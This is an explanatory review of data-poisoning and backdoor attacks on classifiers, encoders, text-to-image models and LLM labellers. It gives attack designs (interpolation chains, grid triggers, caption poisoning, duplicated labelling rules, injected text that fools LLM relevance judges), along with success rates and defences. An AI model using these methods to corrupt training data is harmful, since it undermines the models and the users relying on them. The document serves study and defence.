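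Overall accuracy can hide damage from a repair, just as it can hide a targeted attack. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, repaired backdoored networks with clean examples amounting to 5% of the training set, and compared the accuracy of each class before and after. In one test on CIFAR-100, the repair did well on the usual measures, cutting attack success to 0.05% and raising overall accuracy by 0.72 points, but in each of three runs at least one class lost between 24 and 26 points of accuracy.

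In another test, overall accuracy fell by only 1.91 points while accuracy on the attacker's target class fell by 52 points. With 100 classes of equal size, a 52-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by 0.52 points, and gains in other classes can offset that.

Weighting every class equally in the average doesn't solve the problem. The classes in CIFAR-100 already have equal weight, and on a traffic-sign dataset with classes of unequal size, Song and colleagues found large hidden losses whether or not the average weighted classes equally.

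Checking only the attacker's target class isn't enough. In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair method, the target was never the class that lost most. Different repair methods also tended to damage different classes, so a defender can't use one method's results to predict which classes another will harm.

Some of the smaller losses may be due to chance. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test pictures per class, and the worst of 100 classes will usually look bad even if the repair did no real harm. Losses of 25 or 52 points are too large to be chance. But Song and colleagues didn't repair networks that had never been poisoned for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the damage comes from removing the backdoor and how much from the repair method itself.

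Checking every class takes more verified examples than the repair does. A trusted set of 5% of CIFAR-100 has about 25 pictures per class, and the defender can't fairly test the repaired network on pictures used to repair it. Even with 25 fresh pictures per class, a measured accuracy of around 60% would typically be off by about ten points by chance. Such a test would reveal a 52-point loss in a class's accuracy but could easily miss a ten-point loss.

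## Why is unlabelled data easier to poison?

A stranger can often add an unlabelled example to a training set by posting a picture online. Nobody is likely to look at the picture closely, and the model will label it without human help.

### How a model labels its own data

FixMatch is a widely studied semi-supervised method for classifying pictures. It can reach about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with only 40 labelled pictures and about 50,000 unlabelled ones. It trains on the labelled pictures in the usual way. At each training step it also takes a batch of unlabelled pictures and does three things with each:

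1. It makes a slightly altered copy, for example by flipping or shifting the picture, and computes the class probabilities for that copy.
2. If the highest probability is above a threshold, typically 95%, that class becomes the pseudo-label. If not, FixMatch ignores the picture for now.
3. It makes a heavily altered copy, perhaps with changed colours or a blanked-out patch, and trains the network to predict the pseudo-label for it.

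In slightly simplified notation, Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, give the loss on the unlabelled pictures as

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i m_i}\sum_i m_i\,\ell\big(f(u_i),\,\hat y_i\big),$$

where $u_i$ is the heavily altered copy, $\hat y_i$ is the pseudo-label, and $m_i$ is 1 if the prediction passed the threshold and 0 otherwise. This is the ordinary training loss with the model's guess in place of a recorded label.

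Researchers call the third step consistency regularisation, because it trains the network to give the same answer when a picture changes a little. It also spreads labels, since becoming confident about one picture makes the network more confident about similar ones, which then pass the threshold and become training examples.

This works well if the unlabelled pictures resemble the labelled ones. *C-Score* (2026) warns that if they don't, high confidence may no longer mean that a pseudo-label is right. This is a particular concern in security. *SemiScope* (2026) lists malware classification, fraud detection and intrusion detection among the uses of semi-supervised learning, and in all three some of the data comes from people who want the classifier to fail.

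### Full review would remove the saving

Carlini (2021) argues in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* that reviewing unlabelled data by hand would remove the reason for using it. Engineers use unlabelled data because they don't have to pay anyone to go through it. At ten seconds per label, 40 labels take less than seven minutes and 50,000 take about 139 hours. Anyone who carefully reviewed every unlabelled picture could have labelled them all in about the same time, and the engineers could then have used ordinary supervised learning.

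Quickly checking pictures for irrelevant ones takes less effort than labelling them. It is much easier to decide whether a picture shows a dog than to name the breed, and anyone can throw out a picture that is obviously not a medical scan. But a quick check would pass a real picture of a dog with a faint trigger on it. The reviewer also can't look for a mismatch between the picture and its label, because there is no label yet.

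### A chain from a correct label to a wrong one

Carlini's attack exploits the way labels spread. Suppose the attacker wants a particular picture of a frog to be classified as a truck. Adding the frog to the unlabelled data achieves nothing, since the model will probably give it the pseudo-label "frog". So the attacker picks a truck from the labelled data and adds a series of blends between the two pictures:

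$$x_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,x'+\alpha\,x^*.$$

Here $x'$ is the truck, $x^*$ is the frog, and α runs from 0 to 1. The model soon learns to classify the truck correctly, because the truck is correctly labelled. The next picture in the series is almost identical, so the model becomes confident that it is a truck too and starts training on it. This makes the model more confident that the following picture is a truck, and so on until it classifies the frog as a truck, without the attacker changing any labelled data.

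In one run that Carlini tracked, the model gave the first picture the attacker's label after about ten passes through the data, and the last after about 80. The spacing of the blends mattered a lot. The best of the 11 spacings tested placed blends three times as densely near the labelled picture as near the target. A spacing that left too few blends near the target failed in all eight attempts with 0.1% poison, because the label spread only about 90% of the way to the target.

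Carlini tested the attack on CIFAR-10, SVHN (a set of house numbers) and STL-10 (designed for semi-supervised learning). The models had 40 labels for each of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and 1,000 for STL-10. MixMatch and UDA are other methods that train on their own guesses. The table shows how many of eight attempts succeeded when different shares of the unlabelled data were poisoned.

| Dataset and method | 0.1% poison | 0.2% poison | 0.5% poison |
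|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MixMatch | 5/8 | 6/8 | 8/8 |
| CIFAR-10, UDA | 5/8 | 7/8 | 8/8 |
| CIFAR-10, FixMatch | 7/8 | 8/8 | 8/8 |
| SVHN, MixMatch | 4/8 | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| SVHN, UDA | 5/8 | 5/8 | 6/8 |
| SVHN, FixMatch | 7/8 | 7/8 | 8/8 |
| STL-10, MixMatch | 4/8 | 6/8 | 7/8 |
| STL-10, FixMatch | 6/8 | 8/8 | 8/8 |

Overall, the attack succeeded 67% of the time when 0.1% of the data was poisoned (about 50 pictures in CIFAR-10) and 91% of the time when 0.5% was. The models' accuracy on other pictures did not fall.

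The averages are less certain than you would expect from 64 runs per column, because Carlini reused the same randomly chosen pictures within the table, and the choice of pictures made a big difference. He also trained 1,600 FixMatch models on CIFAR-10, each with a different pairing of 40 labelled pictures and 40 targets. To save time, these runs used half the unlabelled data and a quarter of the training. The attack succeeded in 51% of runs overall, about 85% when the attacker's label was "bird" or "cat", and 25% when it was "horse". Carlini could not explain why some pictures were much easier to attack.

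### Better methods, and more labels

Carlini found that the attack worked better against more accurate methods. With 250 labels and 0.2% poison on CIFAR-10, it succeeded more than 80% of the time against the three newest of seven methods, but rarely against the four older ones, which reached only about 60% accuracy. When Carlini made the three newer methods less accurate by using a smaller network and less training, the attack succeeded less often.

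His explanation is that better methods learn more from unlabelled data, including the poisoned part. He designed the attack while working mainly with the newer methods. This could explain some of the difference, but he thinks that is unlikely because the attack is so simple. Training for less time also gives a label less time to spread along the chain, so the test with weakened methods doesn't isolate accuracy as the cause.

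Giving a model more labels also makes it more accurate, and the attack sometimes succeeded less often when the model had more labels. The next table again shows how many of eight attempts succeeded, all with 0.1% poison.

| Dataset and number of labels | MixMatch | UDA | FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 labels | 5/8 | 5/8 | 7/8 |
| CIFAR-10, 250 labels | 4/8 | 5/8 | 7/8 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | 1/8 | 2/8 | 7/8 |
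| SVHN, 40 labels | 6/8 | 5/8 | 7/8 |
| SVHN, 250 labels | 4/8 | 4/8 | 6/8 |
| SVHN, 4,000 labels | 5/8 | 4/8 | 7/8 |

On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of labels from 40 to 4,000 cut the attack's success rate against MixMatch from 5/8 to 1/8 but made no difference for FixMatch. Even the MixMatch result is uncertain with only eight attempts at each setting. If the extra labels had no effect and the runs were independent, a gap that wide would still arise by chance about 12% of the time. Over the whole table, the attack succeeded in 35 of 48 attempts with 40 labels and in 26 of 48 with 4,000, so extra labels probably help somewhat.

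Extra labels give only limited help because the attack starts from a correctly labelled picture, and most new labels go to pictures that look nothing like the blended ones in the chain. A few labelled pictures of frogs very similar to the target might help more than thousands of other labels, but the defender doesn't know which picture the attacker has chosen.

### Finding the chain during training

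Simple blends are easy to detect because three of them lie on a straight line when each picture is treated as a list of pixel values. Carlini searched for such lines in less than ten minutes. But an attacker can avoid creating these lines by using an image-generating network to produce more natural-looking intermediate pictures. With 1% of the data poisoned, that version of the attack succeeded in nine of ten attempts.

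Carlini's more general defence looks at how predictions change during training. The model's prediction for a clean picture depends on many other pictures, but the prediction for a blend in the chain depends mostly on the blends next to it. The defender therefore records the model's prediction for every unlabelled picture after each epoch, meaning each pass through the data. If $d_k(u)$ is the change in the prediction for picture $u$ after epoch $k$, the defence compares two pictures, in simplified form, by

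$$D(u,v)=\sum_k\big\|d_k(u)-d_{k+1}(v)\big\|^2.$$

A small value means that the prediction for $v$ follows the prediction for $u$ one epoch later, as it would if the label were spreading from $u$ to $v$. For each picture, the defender averages the five smallest values and removes pictures with an unusually low average.

In a typical run, clean pictures scored about 0.02 on average, and every poisoned picture scored below 0.0002. The defence separated the two groups perfectly in every task Carlini tried. When the attack had failed, the defence still found all the poison but also flagged about 0.1% of the clean pictures. The clean pictures that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates of one another, so losing them would do little harm.

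The defender then has to train the model again without the flagged pictures, which doubles the training time. One FixMatch run on a graphics processor took 20 hours for CIFAR-10 and more than five days for STL-10. Carlini did not test the defence on backdoors, and he expected later attacks to defeat it.

### Backdoors without labels

The chain changes the prediction for one picture. Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, planted backdoors that work on many pictures and require no wrong pseudo-labels. To make the trigger produce the label "horse", the attacker poisons the unlabelled data with real pictures of horses that have a faint grid over them. The model learns about horses from the labelled data, correctly gives the poisoned pictures the pseudo-label "horse", and then trains on them. Because the grid is the same every time and much simpler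 than a horse, the model learns to associate the grid with the label "horse".

Most older backdoor attacks fail in this setting. The heavy alterations in FixMatch often cut out or cover a small patch, and they also disrupt faint patterns designed to fool a particular network. Poisoned pictures from other classes tend to get the pseudo-labels of those classes, so the model doesn't connect the trigger with the attacker's label. The grid avoids these problems because it repeats across the whole picture, so part of it survives any crop.

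Shejwalkar and colleagues poisoned 0.2% of the training data in most of their tests, which is 100 pictures on CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time in 14 of the 18 combinations of dataset and training method they report, and between about 50% and 57% of the time in the other four. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than 1.5 points.

The attack worked best when about 0.2% to 0.4% of the data was poisoned. At higher shares it weakened, because some of the poisoned pictures received other pseudo-labels and the network was trained to link the grid with several classes. An attacker who could label the poisoned pictures directly wouldn't have this problem.

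Connor and Emanuele used a more conspicuous trigger, with a small pattern in each corner of the picture. They also distorted the poisoned pictures or blended them with pictures from other classes to make the subject harder to recognise, so that the network would rely more on the trigger. With 1% poison, or 500 pictures, their highest average success rate was 96.9%. But the attack failed when the distortion was too strong, again because the pseudo-labels spread over several classes. It also failed with less than 0.6% poison. With a single patch as the trigger, the attack succeeded 94.5% of the time at 8 × 8 pixels but only 1.4% at 4 × 4 pixels.

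### Is labelled data harder to poison?

The same poison can be more effective without labels. Connor and Emanuele added the trigger to undistorted pictures of the target class and trained FixMatch and an ordinary supervised network on them. Averaged over five target classes, the backdoor succeeded 73.7% of the time with FixMatch and 32.9% with supervised training, though these results varied widely between classes. With moderately distorted pictures, the averages were 93.6% and 82.6%.

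Shejwalkar and colleagues' grid succeeded almost as often with FixMatch on CIFAR-10 (88.1%) as with a supervised network trained on heavily altered pictures (88.9%). Narcissus, an older attack that also leaves labels correct, succeeded 99.5% of the time with that supervised network but almost never with FixMatch. So some attacks that work on supervised training fail on unlabelled data.

Carlini compares his 0.1% poisoning rate with the 1% that a leading clean-label attack needed to change one prediction in a supervised network. The tenfold advantage this suggests comes from comparing two different attacks, and an attacker who can set labels may need only one mislabelled copy of the target.

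These studies assume that the small labelled set is clean and that strangers can add to the unlabelled one. That difference in access is clearer than any difference between the examples themselves, as the experiments don't show that an unlabelled example is always more dangerous than a labelled one. If strangers could also supply pictures for the labelled set, a reviewer who checked only the labels would accept a correctly labelled picture of a horse with a faint grid on it.

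### Newer methods and a newer defence

Later semi-supervised methods remain vulnerable. In *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) poisoned 0.2% of CIFAR-10 with a grid trigger and gave the models 4,000 labels. The backdoor succeeded 93.8% of the time with FixMatch. It succeeded 90.1% of the time with FlexMatch, which adjusts the confidence threshold for each class, and 89.6% with SemiReward, a 2024 method that scores pseudo-labels before using them.

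The usual methods of repairing a poisoned model did little to stop the attack. For the FixMatch model, further training on the labelled pictures reduced the attack's success rate only to 86.5%, and fine-pruning reduced it to 80.6%. Neural attention distillation reduced it to 59.8%, but the model's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.5%.

Wang and colleagues instead change the training itself, in three ways:

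- They blur the pictures to weaken triggers that look like fine, repeated noise.
- Early in training, the model learns which classes an unlabelled picture does *not* belong to. It is easy to connect a trigger with one class, but harder to learn from it that nine others are wrong.
- Later, they blend unlabelled pictures with labelled ones from various classes, so that the trigger appears with many labels.

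The defence lowered the average attack success rate from 84.7% to 1.8%. In the grid test, it reduced accuracy by less than one point on CIFAR-10, but by almost six on CIFAR-100, from 71.1% to 65.4%. The defence also needs more labels. On CIFAR-10, the defended model was 93.4% accurate with 400 labels per class, but only 78.1% accurate with four. A defender with very few labels therefore loses much of the benefit of semi-supervised learning. Wang and colleagues tested five existing attacks, so an attacker who knows about the defence might do better, for example with a trigger that survives blurring.

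### Poisoned encoders

Engineers can also use unlabelled data to train an encoder, a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers called its representation. They then freeze the encoder and train a small classifier on its output. This last step needs only a few labelled examples.

Contrastive learning, a common way to train an encoder, uses no pseudo-labels. It takes two random crops of the same picture and makes their representations similar, while often pushing those of different pictures apart. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, give a standard loss for one picture:

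$$-\log\frac{e^{s(z_1,z_2)/\tau}}{e^{s(z_1,z_2)/\tau}+\sum_k e^{s(z_1,z_k)/\tau}},$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ represent the two crops, the $z_k$ represent other pictures, $s$ measures similarity, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between them.

An attacker can exploit the random crops. In the Noisy Alignment attack, each poisoned picture has a truck on the left and an unrelated picture with the trigger on the right. When one crop contains only the truck and the other only the right-hand side, training makes their representations similar. If someone later trains a classifier on the frozen encoder, the classifier learns to label such representations "truck". It will then label pictures with the trigger as trucks too, even if all its training labels were correct.

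The earliest such attacks pasted a visible patch on pictures of the target class. *FIDA* (2026) describes how later ones used triggers that people can't see and that survive the alterations used in training. Dai and colleagues tested six attacks on CIFAR-10 under the same conditions, with a 1% poisoning rate, "truck" as the target class, and four contrastive learning methods. They then tried four of the attacks on ImageNet100, which has more complex photographs.

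| Attack | Success on CIFAR-10 | Success on ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | about 13% to 39% | near chance |
| PoisonedEncoder | near chance | not tested |
| CorruptEncoder | near chance | not tested |
| CTRL | about 10% to 98% | near chance |
| BLTO | about 91% to 93% | about 10 points lower |
| Noisy Alignment | about 88% to 100% | about 85% to 100% |

PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder failed because they work best when the target class is missing from the unlabelled data. Here the data contained thousands of clean truck images, which interfered with the link between the trigger and the class. The test therefore put these two attacks at a disadvantage, but an attacker often can't choose what else is in the dataset. BLTO and Noisy Alignment worked with all four training methods, so contrastive learning is still vulnerable in 2026, though only to some of the published attacks.

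A user who freezes the encoder keeps any backdoor in it, because the correct labels change only the small classifier. PatchSearch, a defence that *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) describes, finds poisoned pictures in the original training data and removes them. But people who download a finished encoder often don't have that data, as *BackdoorIDS* (2026) points out. Its method needs only the encoder and the picture that the user wants to classify.

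*DEFUSE* (2026) also checks pictures one at a time. It uses publicly available models to reconstruct a picture from its representation, then compares the meaning of the reconstruction with that of the original. If a picture of a dog is reconstructed as a truck, something is probably wrong. This check can also help when the attacker trained and published the encoder. Such an attacker has far more control than one who adds pictures to somebody else's data.

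That extra control matters for some goals. The attack in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) was meant to make an encoder represent any picture with the trigger as if it were one particular image. Two existing poisoning attacks barely moved the representations towards that image in two widely used encoders, so the new attack modified the encoder directly. Encoders trained on pictures with captions can also be attacked through the captions, which act as weak labels.

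### What the attacker needs

Carlini's basic attack requires the attacker to know the exact picture to be misclassified and at least one labelled training example. Someone who wants to disguise their own picture would realistically have the picture, but a training example is harder to get because a company may never publish its labelled data. When the attacker knew none of the training examples, the attack had to poison 1% of the data to succeed in half of the attempts. The target was misclassified every time, but often as a class the attacker hadn't chosen. This happened when a blend in the middle of the chain passed the confidence threshold with an unrelated label, which then spread in both directions.

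An attacker who knows a network's starting weights can use them to make up for missing labels. Engineers often start from a published network, and the attacker can use it to find a picture very close to the target that the network already puts in the desired class. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, this succeeded in eight of ten attempts. Carlini calls it more effective than the basic attack, but the basic attack had succeeded in seven of eight attempts against FixMatch, so the clearer gain was in speed. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that starting from a clean network trained on ImageNet made a backdoor less likely to succeed, though their attacker did not tailor the poison to that network.

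The grid backdoor requires less knowledge. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the classes and the training method but not the network or the data. The attacker still needs suitable pictures of the target class, and must later be able to put the grid on the picture they want misclassified.

Nearly all these experiments used small images, which are convenient for an attacker because a blend of two images is still an image. A program halfway between a harmless file and malware may not run. The results therefore may not carry over to malware detection, where attackers have a stronger motive.

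It is also unclear how much poison a large dataset would require. Carlini mentions an image classifier trained on a billion pictures from Instagram, and 0.1% of those would be a million pictures. The attack succeeded in 16 of 24 attempts on SVHN and 17 of 24 on CIFAR-10, although 0.1% of SVHN was about 600 pictures, 12 times as many as on CIFAR-10. That might mean the share of poisoned pictures matters more than the number, but the two datasets also differ in other ways. A better test would keep the number of poisoned pictures fixed while adding more clean ones.

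## Why are weak labels easier to poison?

With weak labels, an attacker can often choose the label as well as the data, for example by writing a caption or clicking "not spam". An attacker who adds unlabelled pictures to a dataset depends on the model to assign the label they want. Many weak labels also come from the same source, such as a rule or a database, so one change to that source can alter thousands of labels.

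### Rules written by programmers

A labelling rule is a short program that either gives an input a label or abstains. *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2022) describes a common kind of rule for text, which labels every document that contains a certain keyword or matches a pattern. In *Snorkel* (2017), a popular system for writing and combining rules, a rule can also match text against an outside database or reuse the predictions of an existing classifier.

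Suppose a company has 100,000 documents in two classes, and one rule labels 20,000 of them with 90% accuracy. Someone with access to the code reverses the rule's output by changing one word. If no other rule covers those documents, all 20,000 labels change, and the number of wrong ones rises from 2,000 to 18,000. Making the same changes by hand, at ten seconds each, would take about 56 hours. Changing a keyword in the rule can do as much damage if all 20,000 documents contain it. But many rules use a long list of keywords, and changing one affects only the documents that contain it.

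An outsider usually can't edit the rule. They can write documents that contain the keyword, but each document gets them only one label. If the rule consults a public database, they may be able to edit the database instead, which could change as many labels as editing the rule. Snorkel can also generate several rules from one database, so false entries there could corrupt several rules in the same way.

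### How systems combine rules

Rules overlap and often disagree. The simplest way to settle a disagreement is a majority vote, which works well if the rules make independent mistakes. If eleven independent rules are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 92% of the time, but the majority of eleven copies of one such rule is right only 70% of the time.

Many systems go further and give more weight to more accurate rules. They have no correct labels to measure accuracy with, so they estimate it from how often the rules agree. Suppose each rule votes +1 or −1 on every document, and rule $i$ is right with probability $a_i$ in both classes. The product of two votes is +1 when the rules agree and −1 when they disagree. If their mistakes are independent, the average product for rules 1 and 2 is

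$$c_{12}=(2a_1-1)(2a_2-1).$$

Three rules give three such equations, which is enough to find each accuracy:

$$(2a_1-1)^2=\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}.$$

For example, rules with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% have average products of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For the first rule, the formula gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. If we assume that the rule is better than guessing, we take the positive root, so $2a_1-1$ is 0.8 and the estimated accuracy is the correct 90%. Systems that use this formula are called triplet methods.

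Suppose an attacker replaces the two weaker rules with two copies of a rule that is right only 60% of the time. The copies always agree, so their average product is 1. Each agrees with the good rule on 58% of documents, for an average product of 0.16. The formula now estimates that the copies are 100% accurate and the good rule 58% accurate, so the system would always use the copies' label.

Honest programmers can also cause correlated errors by writing several rules from one word list. Arachie and Huang (2020), in *Constrained Labeling for Weakly Supervised Learning*, call misleading correlations between errors part of the key challenge in combining weak labels. The method in *Data Programming* (2016), an early paper on this approach, lets programmers declare that two rules are similar, but an attacker would have no reason to do so.

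In *End-to-End Weak Supervision* (2021), Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski tested several systems by copying one bad rule up to ten times. The older systems quickly lost accuracy, but the researchers' own system, WeaSEL, did not. In another test, the systems had to separate biographies of professors from those of teachers. One rule gave the true label for every biography, another voted by coin flip, and the researchers copied the coin-flip rule up to 2,000 times. Snorkel and the triplet methods ended up no better than guessing, while WeaSEL did as well as a classifier trained on the true labels.

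WeaSEL trains a classifier while it weighs the rules, and adjusts each to agree with the other. This helps against random votes, because no classifier can predict them from the text. A poisoned keyword rule would probably be a harder test, since a classifier can easily learn to recognise a keyword. Both experiments simulated bad rules rather than an outsider trying to corrupt a working system.

### Captions and hashtags

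Models such as CLIP use a form of contrastive learning that compares each picture with its caption from the web, instead of comparing two crops of the picture. Training makes the representations of the picture and its caption similar. The model can then classify a new picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog". Nobody reviews the captions before training. Whoever posts the picture writes the caption or picks the hashtag, so one change usually affects only one label.

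Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, showed that an attacker needs few wrong captions. To make the model classify a particular picture as a basketball, the attacker adds copies of the picture with different captions that mention basketball. If the captions were all the same, the model could learn the false pair by changing its representation of the caption instead of its representation of the picture.

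Three poisoned pairs in a dataset of 3 million produced the attacker's label, one of 1,000 possible classes, in 40% of attempts. In a dataset of 15 million, 15 poisoned pairs succeeded 20% of the time. Both datasets were 0.0001% poisoned, and Carlini and Terzis point out that this is a thousand times smaller than the 0.1% used to poison semi-supervised learning. The counts differ far less, because 0.1% of CIFAR-10 is only about 50 pictures. Poisoning the pairs is also easier, since the attacker can put the target itself into the dataset with the wrong label.

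Backdoors required more poisoned pictures. When Carlini and Terzis put a small patch on 300 of the 3 million pictures (0.01%) and captioned those 300 with the attacker's class, the backdoor worked about half the time.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues later tested the same poison share on the 2.3 million pairs they could still download from that dataset (*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, 2025). Their backdoor worked every time, possibly because they wrote the poisoned captions from templates, while Carlini and Terzis had used captions from the dataset. With another type of image network, they used ten times as much poison to get a similar result. All their models were weak, with at most about 17% accuracy on ordinary test pictures, so the results may not apply to commercial models.

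Most of the poisoned pictures were also easy to detect, because the model represented them very differently from the clean pictures around them. Removing the 10% of pairs that stood out most and retraining cut the success rate of most attacks to below 1%.

The same search found a backdoor that nobody seems to have planted. The dataset contained 798 similar pictures that all had the same caption, about a birthday cake with number-shaped candles. Huang and colleagues searched for a trigger in a publicly released model trained on a related, larger dataset and recovered a pattern resembling the cake. With this pattern added to test pictures, the model gave them the cake label 98.9% of the time.

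### Poisoning one concept at a time

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) attacked models that generate pictures from text in *Nightshade*. These models also learn from captions, though they aren't classifiers. The experiments show how the amount of poison needed depends on the number of correct captions.

The simplest attack pairs pictures with the wrong captions, such as pictures of cats with captions about dogs. Shan and colleagues trained a model on a million pairs. About 2,260 of these related to each concept they attacked. People judged 82% of the pictures the model generated for the attacked concept to be wrong when 500 wrong pairs were added, and 98% when 1,000 were added. Even with 1,000 added, the correct pairs for the concept outnumbered the wrong ones by more than two to one.

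Nightshade needs fewer pictures, usually about 100 to corrupt a concept. Like the clean-label attack with the dog and the fish, it faintly alters correctly captioned pictures, in this case pictures of dogs, so that the model represents them as cats. When Shan and colleagues varied the amount of clean data, the number of poisoned pictures needed rose in proportion to the number of clean captioned pictures of that concept, and averaged 2% of that number. This supports what the truck example suggested, that the amount of poison should be compared with the number of correct examples of the same class rather than with the whole dataset.

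The 2% figure also suggests that an attacker would need many more poisoned pictures against a very large dataset. The word "dog" appears in about 0.1% of the captions in a collection of 600 million pairs, or about 600,000 captions. If the ratio holds at that scale, an attacker would need around 12,000 poisoned pictures to corrupt "dog" in a model trained from scratch. The figure of 100 comes from a model trained on a million pairs, and from already trained models updated with another 100,000 pairs.

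Some people now poison scraped data as a protest. In 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing online movement whose members want to fill the web with misleading or corrupted material. It also described artists who apply Nightshade to their pictures before posting them. The article reports no measurements of the effect on any commercial model, and notes that AI companies filter their data.

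Scattered falsehoods about many subjects would probably do little, because correct material about each subject would outnumber them. A group that agreed on one rare trigger might do more, because Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor in language models of several sizes. TechRadar also warns of harm to hospitals and banks, whose models often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks.

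### Crowd workers

Companies also pay people online to label examples. An outsider can sign up and mislabel everything they receive. Someone who labels 500 of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 controls 1% of the labels. Two such workers could supply the 1,000 wrong labels that Jha and colleagues used for their FLIP backdoor. But FLIP chooses its pictures from the whole dataset, while workers normally label whatever the company sends them, so a real attack would probably need more accounts.

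Having several people label each picture helps if they work independently, but someone who runs several accounts can give the same wrong label from each. This misleads a weighting system just as copied rules do. Rühling Cachay and colleagues say that methods for combining crowd labels usually assume workers make random errors.

### User reports and shared malware files

Spam filters learn from people who click "spam" or "not spam". Each click labels one email, but someone with many accounts can click many times. In *Attacks against machine learning*, a first-hand account from Google, Bursztein (2018) describes at least four large attempts by spammers to shift Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018 by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He does not say how many reports they sent or whether the filter got worse. He recommends limiting how many examples each user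 can contribute to training.

Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, considers poisoning a far greater danger to one of its spam models than specially disguised emails. It explains on its research site, Securelist, that attackers can't interact with the model directly but may be able to influence its training data.

People attack ratings in a similar way. Bursztein describes how users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star reviews for CNN's app in 2017. The reviews lowered the app's public score directly, so they aren't evidence that anyone misled a trained classifier.

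The clearest documented damage comes from malware detection. Antivirus companies share suspicious files and look at one another's verdicts, and automated systems use both to decide what to detect. On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software wrongly flagged three harmless programs, including a printer installer, which affected hundreds of thousands of customers. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, by Jia and Batchelder of Microsoft (2013), traced the errors to an attack. The day before the errors, someone had sent the company hundreds of harmless files containing fragments of the patterns that antivirus products use to recognise malware. Microsoft corrected the errors within eight hours.

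According to the talk's slides (Batchelder and Jia, 2013), attackers submitted files and usage data through Tor, which hides where traffic comes from. A classifier trained on the verdicts of the system they attacked would have learned the same errors, though that system may not have been a trained classifier itself.

Other cases are less certain. In 2015, Reuters reported claims by former Kaspersky employees that the company had altered harmless files to look malicious and sent them anonymously to VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many antivirus products. They said the aim was to make rivals flag the harmless originals. Kaspersky denied this and said it had itself been a victim in November 2012, when an unknown party caused it to flag files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam.

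Experiments have shown that false labels can spread this way. Krebs on Security (2015) recounts one that Kaspersky publicised in 2010. A German computer magazine made ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that Kaspersky had detected them as malicious. Within a week and a half, other companies had declared all ten dangerous. Their verdicts were effectively copies, so a system that counted them as independent confirmation would have been misled. The head of Dr.Web, another antivirus company, also told Krebs about testing rivals with harmless files.

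### Labels written by another model

*Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026), a study of software vulnerabilities, notes that engineers increasingly use language models to label training data. The model reads each document along with a shared set of instructions and returns a label. Unlike a pseudo-label, which comes from the classifier being trained, this label comes from a separate model. Anyone who writes a document can add text that influences its label. Changing the shared instructions could affect every label, but an outsider rarely has access to them.

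In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) asked nine language models to rate how well a passage answered a search query, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Some passages were strings of 100 random words with the query inserted, so the correct rating was always 0. With the simplest instructions, GPT-4 rated about 26% of these passages "perfectly relevant". More detailed instructions reduced the problem, and the newer GPT-4o was much harder to fool.

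Stating at the start of a passage that it contained the exact answer was generally less effective than inserting the query. When the rest of the passage was random words, the statement had no effect on most of the larger models. The usual check, comparing the model's labels with people's, could miss the weakness. GPT-4 agreed with human judges about as well as people agree with one another, because ordinary test passages are seldom written to fool the model.

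Those models are old, but newer systems remain vulnerable. In *Ranked but Not Stopped*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted text into news articles and changed the topic label to the attacker's choice in 15% to 54% of cases, depending on the system. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports that manipulated industrial documents misled language models in 65.1% of 3,000 trials. The rate was 59% for customs classification and 64% for chemical hazard classification.

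These experiments measured wrong labels, not the accuracy of classifiers trained on them. An attacker would still need to get enough altered documents into the training set to outweigh the correct ones.

Even without an attacker, a language model can make the same mistake on many similar documents, and adding more of its labels doesn't average that mistake out. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that, for statistical conclusions drawn from labelled text, 100 human labels controlled false positives better than 100,000 labels from a model.

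### The case for weak labels

Weak labels are popular because they are cheap in bulk, and labels from good rules can train a good classifier. Rühling Cachay and colleagues compared classifiers trained on labels from rules with classifiers trained on correct labels. The table gives their F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines the share of actual positives that a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right.

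| Task and number of rules | A few correct labels | Rules, majority vote | Rules, WeaSEL | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor or teacher, 99 rules | 73.3 (250 labels) | 85.4 | 87.0 | 90.7 |
| Film reviews, 136 rules | 68.8 (250 labels) | 80.9 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Product reviews, 175 rules | 84.2 (500 labels) | 84.2 | 86.6 | 92.9 |

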